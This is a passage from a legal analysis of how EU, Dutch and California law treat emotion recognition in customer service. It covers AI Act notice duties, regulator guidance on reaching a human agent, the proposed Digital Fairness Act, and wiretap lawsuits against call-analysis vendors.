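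High-risk status adds duties beyond the notice to customers. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Some of these duties would have helped the buyers in earlier cases. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and the metric used, so a call centre could see whether "87%" means that 87% of recordings get the right label. Article 13 requires instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, which Budapest Bank lacked.

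The provider must also put the system through an assessment before selling it. For emotion recognition, an outside body must do this unless the provider has fully applied the EU's official technical standards.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 26(11) it must also tell customers if the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them, which goes a little further towards explaining how the company uses the result. Some deployers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers that assess individuals. An online shop that scores its callers' moods would normally not have to do this. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter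 #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

None of these duties applies yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

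Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A call centre could buy a voice tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk safeguards.

The wording of Article 111(2) covers the whole Act except the bans in Article 5, so a company could argue that an older emotion recognition system does not need a notice under Article 50(3) either. The European Commission disagrees, writing that every system covered by Article 50 had to comply from 2 August 2026, whenever it came on the market, with a short delay only for marking AI-generated content. A company that relied on the literal reading would be taking a considerable risk, but only a court can settle the question.

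### One angry customer in three channels

Suppose a customer's internet has been down for nine days and the company has just sent him a full bill. He is angry, and he can contact the company by chat, phone or a video avatar in its app.

A customer types in a company's chat, "Nine days without internet and you charge me the full price?" Software labels the message "angry", and the company therefore moves him up the queue and offers a refund. The customer must be told that the chatbot is AI. Article 50(3) does not require the company to tell him about the label, because the software analysed only his words. If it also estimated his mood from how fast and how hard he typed, the company would have to notify him, because the Commission's draft treats keystrokes as behavioural biometric data.

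If a customer phones a company and software analyses his voice and shows "angry" on the employee's screen, the company must tell him about the emotion recognition. Article 50(1), which requires disclosure of the AI itself, does not apply because he is talking to a person. If a voice bot answers instead, he must be told both that it is AI and that it infers his emotions. The provider is responsible for the first disclosure and the deployer for the second, so two companies may each be responsible for part of the same notice.

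In the app, he speaks to a lifelike avatar while his phone's camera films him, and software infers anger from his frown and his voice. Both duties apply again. The avatar might also count as a deep fake, which Article 50(4) requires the deployer to disclose as artificial. The European Commission counts realistic AI-generated human avatars as "persons" that a deep fake can imitate, even if they resemble nobody in particular, as long as the content would falsely appear authentic. One message could meet all three duties, such as "You are talking to an AI-generated character, and software estimates your emotions from your face and voice."

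| How he contacts the company | Must he learn that it is AI? (Article 50(1)) | Must he learn about the emotion recognition? (Article 50(3)) | High-risk from 2 December 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, software analyses his words | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot, software also infers mood from his typing rhythm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call with an employee, software analyses his voice | No | Yes | Yes |
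| Call with an employee, software analyses only a transcript | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Call with a voice bot that infers emotion from his voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video avatar, software analyses his face and voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transcripts are the least certain case. A lawyer could argue that a transcript contains biometric data because it comes from technical processing of a voice. But software that analyses only the transcript has the customer's words without vocal features such as a tremor. The position changes if the system also uses the customer's pauses, speed or interruptions, which describe how he speaks.

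### Should words alone fall outside the duty?

The European Commission gives one example of inference from text, a system that analyses typed words "to define the style or the tone of a certain article". It concludes that such a system does not use biometric data. The same reasoning applies to a customer's typed complaint, because the meaning of a sentence is not a physical or behavioural characteristic of the person who typed it.

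There are good reasons to leave text out of the rule. A customer in a chat can delete an angry sentence before he sends it, but a caller has no such control over her voice. A rule for text would also be very broad. Any system that answers complaints has to take some account of the customer's dissatisfaction, so nearly every chatbot, survey tool and email sorter might need a notice, and customers would soon ignore them all. The Commission warns of "banner blindness" in its advice on telling people about AI. Customers who use a chat also have other protection, since Article 50(1) requires that they be told about the AI and the GDPR entitles them to know what the company does with their data.

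However, the label "angry" moves the customer to the same queue and triggers the same offer whether it came from his voice or his words. He may know that he is talking to AI and still reasonably assume that it only tries to answer his question, without classifying his mood. A company can also avoid the duty by analysing transcripts instead of recordings and still learn much of what it wanted to know.

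Whether accuracy is a good reason to require a notice for voices and faces but not for text depends on what the notice is for. Software tends to tell positive from negative better in text than in voice, as the research in the first section found. If the notice is meant to warn people about unreliable judgements, it makes sense to concentrate on voices and faces. If it is meant to tell people that a company knows how they feel and is acting on it, the Act covers the weaker method and leaves out the stronger one. The European Commission describes the purpose as making people aware of systems that can intrude on their privacy, which fits the second aim better.

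Concern about too many notices is a strong reason to exempt chatbots that simply respond to an upset message in a suitable tone. It is a much weaker reason to exempt systems that create an emotion label, store it and use it to decide how to treat the customer, because companies have to build these systems deliberately and many chatbots do not need them. A rule that covered such labels whatever their source would protect chat customers without requiring a notice on every reply. The Commission could not introduce this rule through guidelines, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition is limited to biometric data, and only the Parliament and the Council can change that definition.

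### Customers and staff on the same call

The Act treats the employee on the call differently from the customer. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and notifying people does not lift the ban. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists this among the bans that took effect in February 2025. The maximum fine is EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

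The Act's preamble justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work. An employee who refuses to let software judge her mood may fear for her job, while a customer can usually go to another company. But a customer disputing a payment has less choice than one buying shoes, because he can only complain to the bank that holds his money.

A call includes both the customer's voice and the employee's, so the same software can be legal to use on one and banned on the other. In its separate 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gives the example of a call centre, which may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. It may use emotion recognition to train staff only if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

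In practice, the company has to keep the employee's voice away from the emotion software. This is easy if the phone system records each side on its own track. If both voices are on one track, the software has to separate the speakers first, and a mistake could give the employee an emotion score. The company should also check the advice on her screen, because "Speak more slowly" can come from simply measuring her pace, but "You sound irritated" requires the software to infer her emotion, which the Act bans.

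The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not seem to stop a company from judging staff by their customers' emotions, because those emotions are not the employees' own. A manager could still compare employees by how many angry callers each one had. Software intended for evaluating workers is high-risk under a different point of Annex III, but those rules also do not apply until December 2027. California legislators have considered a bill on emotion inference at work.

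### Would the bans on manipulation reach an emotion-driven sales pitch?

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) ban two kinds of manipulation. Neither ban depends on biometric data, so both could apply to a text chatbot that doesn't require notice under Article 50(3). It is unclear whether they would cover a company that times its offers to a customer's mood.

Suppose a woman calls her insurer after a burglary. A voice agent detects that she is frightened, offers her an expensive "total protection" policy and falsely says the price is valid only today. She buys the policy.

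Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The false deadline is deceptive, and the company might also struggle to defend an offer whose trigger she could not see. Without the false deadline, the case against the company would be weaker because, according to the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulation.

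The technique must also appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a choice she would not otherwise have made. This is hard to prove for one customer. The best evidence would probably be the company's sales tests, if they showed that frightened callers bought the policy far more often than calm ones.

Finally, the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A policy for EUR 15 a month that she can cancel would hardly meet this condition, but a large loan on terms she could not afford might well. The company does not have to intend the distortion, but the harm requirement will exclude most everyday sales.

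Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability to distort their behaviour, whatever technique it uses. The harm must again be significant, and the vulnerability must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fear after a burglary, a bad mood or a lonely evening would not qualify. The ban could apply if the software picked out callers in serious debt, or if most of the callers it labelled "anxious" had a lasting mental illness. Of the earlier examples, the ban is most likely to cover Kempe's hypothetical platform that finds gambling addicts and sends them casino advertisements. Heavy gambling losses are significant harm, but it would still have to be shown that addiction counts as a disability or puts someone in a specific social or economic situation.

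Older consumer law fits the burglary case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive selling, and Article 9 requires authorities and courts to consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The Directive does not require significant harm. It is often hard to prove what a trader knew about a customer's state of mind, but an insurer that stores the label "frightened" next to the time of the offer has created a record of what it knew.

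## Dutch regulators on emotion recognition and the right to reach a person

Under the AI Act, a company must tell callers that software is estimating their emotions, but a caller who objects can do little except hang up. Two Dutch regulators have worked on other options. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), studied emotion recognition in 2025, then joined the consumer authority, the Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM), in an effort to make sure that customers can get past a chatbot and speak to an employee.

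### The 2025 study

The AP published its study on 15 July 2025 in the fifth edition of its report on AI and algorithms, according to the *Netherlands* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The authority looked at customer service departments that analyse callers' voices, wearables such as smartwatches that measure stress, and language models that respond to a user's mood.

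The Dutch Personal Data Authority (AP, 2025) reports in a press release that it is not always clear how emotion recognition systems work or whether their results are reliable. People also do not always know that a company is using the technology, or which data it draws on. The AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that emotion recognition requires reliable technology and that "that is often not the case now". The press release gives the regulator's judgement but no new measurements, accuracy figures or company names.

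Wolfsen's reasons place him among those who doubt that outward signs reveal emotions. He said that people experience and express emotions differently depending on culture and age, and that a loud voice does not always express anger. The AP warned that careless use could lead to discrimination. For example, if software labelled speech in one regional accent as angry more often than speech in another, employees would receive more warnings about callers from that region.

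Wolfsen called the use of emotion recognition an ethical question and said society should decide democratically whether to allow it, in what form and for what purpose. The AP did not call for a ban. EU legislators had already answered part of the question by banning the technology at work and permitting it on customers.

Since the AI Act's notice duty took effect, callers should know about the emotion analysis, but people who type to a language model may still not know about it.

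### An opinion, then a draft guideline

On 2 October 2025 the AP and ACM published a joint opinion on chatbots in customer service. The regulators want organisations to always give customers the option of speaking to an employee, to make clear when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to prevent incorrect, evasive or misleading answers (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP and ACM*, 2025). They had seen complaints increase rapidly, and ACM's research had found that the lack of human contact was one of customers' biggest annoyances. The regulators also asked the European Commission for rules on chatbot design.

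One of the regulators' complaints is that chatbots sometimes "talk people down without really solving the problem". This complaint concerns emulated empathy, though they do not use the term.

In April 2026 the regulators asked companies, researchers and customers to submit their views by 17 May. ACM acknowledged that some people find it convenient to reach customer service at any time. It planned to publish a draft guideline in the summer and the final version in the autumn.

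The draft came out late, on 30 November. *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that anyone can comment until 11 January 2027, after which the regulators will prepare the final version. The guideline will not be binding, and a company cannot be fined for ignoring it. But it builds on consumer law, the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which are binding, so a company that ignores it may be breaking one of those laws.

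The draft has five principles. An organisation should make clear that the chatbot is a chatbot, make it accessible to everyone, ensure that its information is correct, provide effective contact with an employee when necessary, and keep watching the risks. On contact with an employee, the regulators give fairly practical advice:

- The most customer-friendly option is to let people choose between the chatbot and an employee at the start. A separate button in the chat is an alternative.
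- After failing to understand a question a few times, the chatbot should transfer the customer.
- Questions about illness, debt, a death or a divorce should go to a person straight away.
- Employees need not be available day and night, but customers must get an answer within a reasonable time.

None of the five principles is about emotion inference. The draft comes closest in its advice on chatbots that seem human. The regulators object to human names, which researchers found on two out of three Dutch chatbots they examined, as well as to labels such as "virtual assistant" and animations that suggest someone is typing. Wolfsen has called simulated typing and delays misleading, according to *Waarom zijn chatbots bij de klantenservice zo irritant*, an article by the Dutch broadcaster EO. He could make a similar argument against a chatbot that writes "I know how you feel", but the principles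 do not mention sympathetic wording.

The Dutch regulators' draft advice on disclosure is stricter than the Commission's, which usually accepts one prominent notice. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports that the draft recommends keeping a notice beside the text field throughout the conversation.

The advice on illness, debt and bereavement also weakens the argument that companies need emotion inference to find customers in difficulty. A chatbot that follows the draft would transfer a customer because she wrote that her husband had died, without estimating how she felt. Sorting by topic would still miss a customer who is frightened about money and asks only for her balance, but software that looks for fear in typed messages would probably miss her too.

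### How hard it is to reach an employee

The Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumer association, polled more than 10,000 people in 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (August 2026) reported that nearly 90% of them disliked the idea of chatbots. Among those who had used one, seven in ten got no answer to their question. Many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee.

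The respondents belonged to a consumer association's panel, whose members may be more critical than the average customer. They may also remember failed chats better than quick, successful ones. So the share of all chats that fail is probably below seven in ten.

The association also checked the customer service of 100 companies. At 35 of them, customers could not save their chatbot conversations, which makes it harder to prove later what the company promised. Since May 2022, companies have had to put a telephone number and email address where they are easy to find on their websites. The association says many do not, and names the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, the electronics retailer Coolblue and the postal company PostNL.

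Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 8* (2025) reports on a survey for the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, the European Commission's review of consumer law. In it, 44% of consumers said they had struggled to resolve a problem because they could reach only a chatbot, and 65% wanted a right to ask for a person. The law firm cautions that the review's surveys measure subjective impressions and that the data is often of limited quality.

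### Leaving the analysed channel

A notice tells a customer what is happening in the channel she is using, while being able to reach an employee lets her leave that channel. She doesn't have to give a reason, and she can do it even if the company never told her about the software.

The man in the earlier example, whose internet had been down for nine days, does not know that software labels his typed complaint "angry." If he presses a button to speak to an employee, the chatbot stops classifying what he types.

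The button helps him less if the company also analyses calls with employees, as Budapest Bank did, though he would at least hear a notice on the phone. If the company passes on a summary of the chat, the employee may also see the label "angry" on her screen before he speaks.

The right to object under data protection law can stop the analysis while the customer stays in the same channel, provided the company relies on legitimate interest. A customer who wants to talk to a person without being analysed may therefore need both this right and the right to reach a person. The Dutch draft covers only contact with an employee, so a company could follow its advice and still score every caller's voice.

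Waiting times also matter, because if the chatbot answers at once and the telephone queue takes forty minutes, many customers will stay with the chatbot whatever they think of the analysis. "A reasonable time" leaves companies a lot of room, whereas California has set a fixed limit. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that from 1 January 2027 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must connect a customer with a human agent within 15 minutes of the request or schedule the conversation within one business day. Local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

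A right to reach a person on request would also reduce companies' need to use emotion inference to decide which customers get an employee. Some companies use it this way, so a caller who sounds furious gets through while a polite one stays with the machine. This rewards shouting and penalises anyone whose distress the software fails to detect.

### No general right under EU law

EU consumers have no cross-sector right to demand human contact when a company uses a chatbot, though several narrower rules exist. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, describes the lack of a cross-sector right as a gap that the Commission's review revealed.

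The Consumer Rights Directive requires companies to give customers their telephone number and email address before a contract is made. The EU's Court of Justice has held that customers must be able to contact a company directly, quickly and effectively. *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots*, a Dutch law firm's article on bz.nl, explains that articles 3:15d and 6:230m of the Dutch Civil Code contain similar duties. Inside Privacy's lawyers conclude that a chatbot cannot replace these channels. But a duty to publish a telephone number does not specify who must answer it. A company could argue that a voice bot that solves most problems in two minutes is direct, quick and effective, and probably more so than waiting in a queue for a person.

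The rule is clearer for financial services sold at a distance, where a 2023 EU directive gives customers a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Ireland's finance minister signed the Irish version in July 2026, according to the Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026). The Digital Services Act bars online platforms and other intermediaries from relying only on automated tools for contact with their users.

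The table applies these rules to a few ordinary situations.

| Situation | Does EU law give the customer a right to a person? |
|---|---|
| She asks an online insurer about a policy before buying it | Yes |
| She disputes a payment on a bank account that she opened online | Only in justified cases |
| He complains to a social network or online marketplace | Yes, to a means of contact that is not fully automated |
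| A lender's software rejects his loan application without human involvement | Yes, to a human review of the decision |
| He disputes his internet bill | No express right, though the company must provide a telephone number and email address |
| She wants to return shoes to an online shop that sells its own stock | No express right, though the company must provide a telephone number and email address |

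Freshfields' lawyers consider it unnecessary to restrict chatbots if a company also offers email and telephone. That is reasonable as long as a person answers, but the Dutch respondents had trouble reaching one. The main argument against a general right to reach a person is cost, since employees are more expensive than software. Cost is also an argument for the right. In EO's article a commentator, Mekic, says that a company offering good human service has higher costs and can lose out to competitors that do not. A rule that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage. Small firms would feel the expense most, and California exempts them through a revenue threshold.

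### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The proposal aims to give consumers the same level of protection online as offline (European Commission, *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age*, 2026). In its July 2025 consultation, the Commission had listed customer service chatbots among the problems to address (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act*, 2025).

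Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, says in a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026), that the proposal includes a right to a human contact person. She gives the example of a passenger who claims compensation for a cancelled flight, gets stuck in a chatbot loop and eventually gives up. She does not say how quickly a company would have to respond, or whether it could analyse customers' emotions while they talk to an employee.

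The Act would also replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the law that best fits the insurer who exploits a customer's fear after a burglary. The new rules would apply directly in every member state, both offline and online. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), several of the Act's articles are relevant to sales that respond to emotion.

Article 5(3) of the proposal widens the definition of a vulnerable consumer. The old directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A customer who has just been burgled would probably qualify, but one who is annoyed about a bill would not. The consumer law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, in *Assessing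 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, pointing out that exhaustion, emotional distress or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. Many such states would not be grave enough to meet the proposal's test, and they are the ones that emotion inference is most likely to pick up.

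Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiles that use specially protected data, such as health data. An emotion label is usually not specially protected, so a shop could still show an offer to someone its software had marked as lonely. In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it.

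Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable. Companies would not have to collect more data to find out, but one that already infers emotions may know enough for the ban to apply. It could argue that its software is too inaccurate to provide reasonable certainty, though that would be hard to reconcile with having paid for the software and acted on the label.

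Article 10 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate, and an annex lists ten practices that are always unfair. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, these include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A chatbot that answers every request to cancel with another sympathetic plea to stay might fall under this ban.

Article 17 mainly requires companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing cookies so tiresome that people blamed the law. The same could happen with an opt-out from emotion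 inference if customers had to find the setting at every company they deal with.

All of these articles restrict what a company may do to a customer after guessing her mood, but none requires it to ask before guessing. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. For a group with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, that is EUR 120 million, twice the maximum it could be fined under the AI Act for a missing emotion recognition notice.

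The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and either may change it. The rules would apply twelve months after the Act enters into force, so companies would not have to comply before late 2028 even if the two institutions agreed within a year.

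## California: consent to call analysis, privacy opt-outs and a rule for workers

California has no law written for companies that infer their customers' emotions. Callers have to rely on laws made for other purposes: a 1967 act against eavesdropping, the state's general privacy act and a 2019 law on hidden bots. A law signed in September 2026 bans emotion inference, but only when employers use it on workers. The state will also soon limit how long large companies can keep a customer waiting for a human agent.

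For example, a woman in Fresno might phone a large furniture retailer because her new sofa arrived with a broken leg. She hears a message that "this call may be recorded for quality purposes", and an employee answers. Nobody tells her that an outside vendor's software is also analyzing the call. The software transcribes the call as she speaks, infers from her voice and words that she is angry, and shows that label on the employee's screen. The retailer then saves the label in her customer file.

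### Consent from everyone on the call

Federal law generally allows someone to intercept a call if one party agrees. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires the consent of all parties. Three of its sections come up again and again in suits over AI on service calls:

- Section 631 prohibits wiretapping, including attempts to learn the contents of a message in transit.
- Section 632 prohibits using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation.
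- Section 632.7 prohibits recording certain calls on mobile and cordless phones, whether or not the conversation is confidential.

A caller can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving actual harm, according to the National Law Review. A vendor that listened to 10,000 calls without consent could owe $50 million, which makes these cases attractive to class-action lawyers.

The act poses little legal risk to the retailer itself. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court explained that a business may record a call if it tells the other person at the start. The woman in Fresno heard the message and stayed on the line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Turner v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2024) that a company taking part in a conversation is not wiretapping or eavesdropping on it. These sections would therefore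 probably not stop the retailer from running its own emotion software on its own computers.

The vendor is in a different position, because the woman did not know it was there. Courts start from two older telephone cases. In 1975 an appeal court found that a speaker who taped his own call with equipment from the telephone company had not committed wiretapping. In 1985 the California Supreme Court held a person liable for secretly listening on an extension line at the invitation of one of the speakers, and called such a listener an "unannounced second auditor". Judges now use two tests to decide whether AI software is more like the tape recorder or the listener.

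Under the extension test, which a federal court applied in *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the vendor is a tool of its client unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Under the capability test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), the vendor is more than a tool if it could use them for its own purposes. If the furniture retailer's vendor had a contract that allowed it to train its models on recorded calls but had never done so, it would pass the extension test and fail the capability test.

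Judge Charles Breyer gave two reasons for the capability test in *Javier*. One clause of section 631 already punishes the use of intercepted information, so requiring proof of use under the other clauses would make that clause redundant. And in the 1985 case, the court did not consider how the listener had used what he heard. The test also makes practical sense, because a caller cannot find out what a vendor does with her call until a lawsuit gives her access to its documents.

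The test might treat ordinary suppliers as wiretappers, because almost any online software could reuse the data it handles. Courts have limited this risk somewhat by demanding specific facts. In *Turner*, a suit over customer chats at Honda, the judge first dismissed the complaint because it alleged only that Salesforce's software transcribed and analysed the chats for Honda. The judge let the case go ahead after the plaintiff added that Salesforce could use the chats to improve its own products. Federal judges in California still disagree about which test is right.

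### Ambriz v. Google

The best-known suit of this kind concerns Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which answers callers with a virtual agent or assists a company's human agents during calls. Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon's customer service, sued Google in October 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI 'Eavesdropped' on Customer Service Calls, Lawsuit Says* (2023) reported that the software gave companies transcripts, guidance and analysis of "customer attitudes". The suit therefore touches on emotion, but Ambriz complained mainly that Google listened without telling him.

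The judge dismissed the first complaint in 2024 because the act exempts telephone companies and their agents. The plaintiffs amended it, and on 10 February 2025 she let the claims proceed, as the law firm ZwillGen reported in *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). She applied the capability test. Google's terms allowed it to train its models on the calls with its client's permission, and she found it illogical that Google would reserve a right to do something it could not do (Top Class Actions, 2025).

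The plaintiffs have since filed a third amended complaint. They argue that Google needed consent of its own and cannot rely on the privacy policies of the companies they called, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). Google filed its reply on 10 September 2026, arguing that the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions" that defeat their claims, MLex reports. Almost three years after Ambriz sued, the two sides were still arguing over whether the complaint was legally sufficient, and the court had not decided whether Google broke the law.

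### Which suits are about emotion

Few of the complaints focus on emotion. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, AT&T customers sued a call-analysis software company, and their allegations included undisclosed sentiment detection. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that in that case, in November 2025, a federal court in California adopted the capability test and found that a third party's alleged phrase-spotting, AI analysis and sentiment detection could amount to eavesdropping. Another federal judge had also refused to dismiss *Busby v. Invoca, Inc* (2025).

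A complaint against the clothing company Patagonia describes software by the vendor Talkdesk that assesses a customer's "emotional state" from tone and phrasing, as quoted in The Record's *Patagonia invaded privacy by using AI to analyze customer service interactions*. But the complaint does not make clear which Talkdesk features Patagonia used, so the software may not have analyzed emotion on these calls.

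In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a woman sued over RingCentral software that transcribed calls to dental clinics and analysed their sentiment. She relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which has an exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. Farley and Saladrigas report that the Illinois court applied the exception because AI analysis was part of the service RingCentral sold. On that reasoning, a vendor that advertises emotion inference as its core product may be safer under federal law than one that does it incidentally. Callers have a better basis for a claim under the California act, which requires consent from all parties.

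Other suits are about recording, or about AI that listens for a different purpose. The callers in *Turner* objected to software that identified Chase Bank customers by their voices. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a Domino's customer objected to a third party's voice assistant taking her order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss that case. *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in July 2026, concerns a voice agent that answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant.

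| Case | Whose callers | Does the complaint concern emotion? | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Verizon and other companies | Marginally, through "customer attitudes" | Google's motion to dismiss awaited a ruling in September 2026 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | AT&T | Yes, among other analysis | The court let the claim proceed in November 2025 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Dental clinics | Yes, among other analysis | The court dismissed it in January 2026, but the plaintiff could file again |
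| Suit against Patagonia | Patagonia | Yes, though its use there is unclear | The plaintiff filed the complaint |
| *Turner v. Nuance* | Chase | No, voice identification | The court let the wiretapping and eavesdropping claims proceed in May 2024 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Domino's | No, order-taking | The court let the claims proceed |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Chipotle | No, order-taking and AI training | The plaintiff filed the complaint in July 2026 |

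Even in the cases that mention emotion analysis, it serves mainly as evidence that the vendor did more than a tape recorder would. If the AT&T customers win, it will be because an undisclosed outsider listened to them. Invoca's clients could then ask callers to consent to the outsider's presence, or the vendor could give up any right to reuse the calls, without anyone having to stop labelling callers as angry.

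### Weak points in a caller's case

A caller who sues in federal court has to show a concrete injury. In *Lien v. Talkdesk* (2025), a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by customers of two clothing retailers because their conversations were "simply not private or personal enough", according to Inside Class Actions' *Recording of Customer Service Call Not Private or Personal Enough* (2025). A call about a broken sofa seems similar, but the woman in Fresno could reply that the software also collected information about her anger, which is more personal. The plaintiff in *Lisota* established an injury by comparing secret listening to the old civil wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs, but she had called a dental clinic, not a retailer.

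State courts can be less strict than federal courts about injury. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, think the plaintiff in *Thompson* probably left out federal claims to keep her case in a California court for this reason.

Section 631 also covers only the "contents or meaning" of a message. In *Turner*, the court distinguished the message a person intends to convey from facts about the call, such as its time and length. Nuance argued that identifying a voice involved no contents, but lost because the complaint alleged that the software also analysed word choice and grammar. That leaves open whether section 631 covers a tool that measures only pitch, pace and volume. Its vendor could argue that tone is not content. A caller could answer that tone changes what words mean, since "great, thanks" in a furious voice is a complaint.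 If the vendor is right, section 631 protects callers' words but not their tone, whereas the EU's notice duty covers emotions inferred from a voice but not from words.

Section 632.7 seemed easier to use because the call need not be confidential, and the plaintiff in *Thompson* relies on it (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, *The Wave Continues to Build*, 2026). But in June 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Papa John's and its call-centre operator, finding that the section does not apply if one side uses internet telephony (Daily Journal, *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones*, 2026). Many call centres use it, so if other judges follow her, the section will protect few people who phone customer service.

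The legislature could also weaken the act. A bill, SB 690, would exempt interception and recording for a "commercial business purpose", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Judge Tosses California Digital Wiretapping Claim*. Almost any service call has such a purpose. In October 2026, Bleicher and Landis were still describing new suits under the existing rules.

### Written consent, but only for lie detection and voiceprints

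Another section of the 1967 act sets a much higher standard for consent. Section 637.3 of the Penal Code, reproduced on Public.Law, prohibits using any system that examines "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether someone's statements are true without that person's prior express written consent. Staying on the line after a recorded message would not be enough. An injured person can claim $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater.

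Emotion software examines much the same signals as a voice-stress machine, but usually for a different purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California considered the section in *Balanzar v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2023), a suit over a system that recognised an investment firm's customers by their voices. The plaintiff argued that checking a caller's identity was a form of lie detection. The court disagreed, holding that the section covers only systems that test whether statements are true, and dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiff to amend it. The judge in *Turner* followed this ruling a year later.

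Section 637.3 would not protect the woman, because the label "angry" is not a judgment about whether her sofa really has a broken leg. It would probably protect a policyholder whose insurer used software to treat a trembling voice as a sign of a false claim. Even if the vendor called the product "emotion analysis" or "risk scoring", a court would have to consider what the insurer used it for.

The section's narrowness is a little odd given its history. In May 1978, experts told a state Assembly committee that people are often under stress for reasons other than lying, and that the machines would mistake this stress for lies. Legislators responded by requiring written consent, but only for the kind of voice analysis that existed at the time. Critics of emotion inference today make almost the same objection as those experts.

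Illinois requires written opt-in consent for a different use of the voice. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company must tell a person in writing, and get a written release, before it collects a voiceprint, a fingerprint or a scan of the face or hand. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can seek $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

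However, a voiceprint identifies a person, so the Illinois law probably doesn't cover software that labels a caller as angry but cannot recognise her. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge let an Illinois woman's claim against Meta continue because the two sides still disputed whether the company had obtained her voice recordings in a form that could identify her. The law also exempts banks that are subject to federal financial privacy rules, so the bank customer with a shaking voice could not use it even if her bank had made a voiceprint.

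### Is an inferred emotion personal information?

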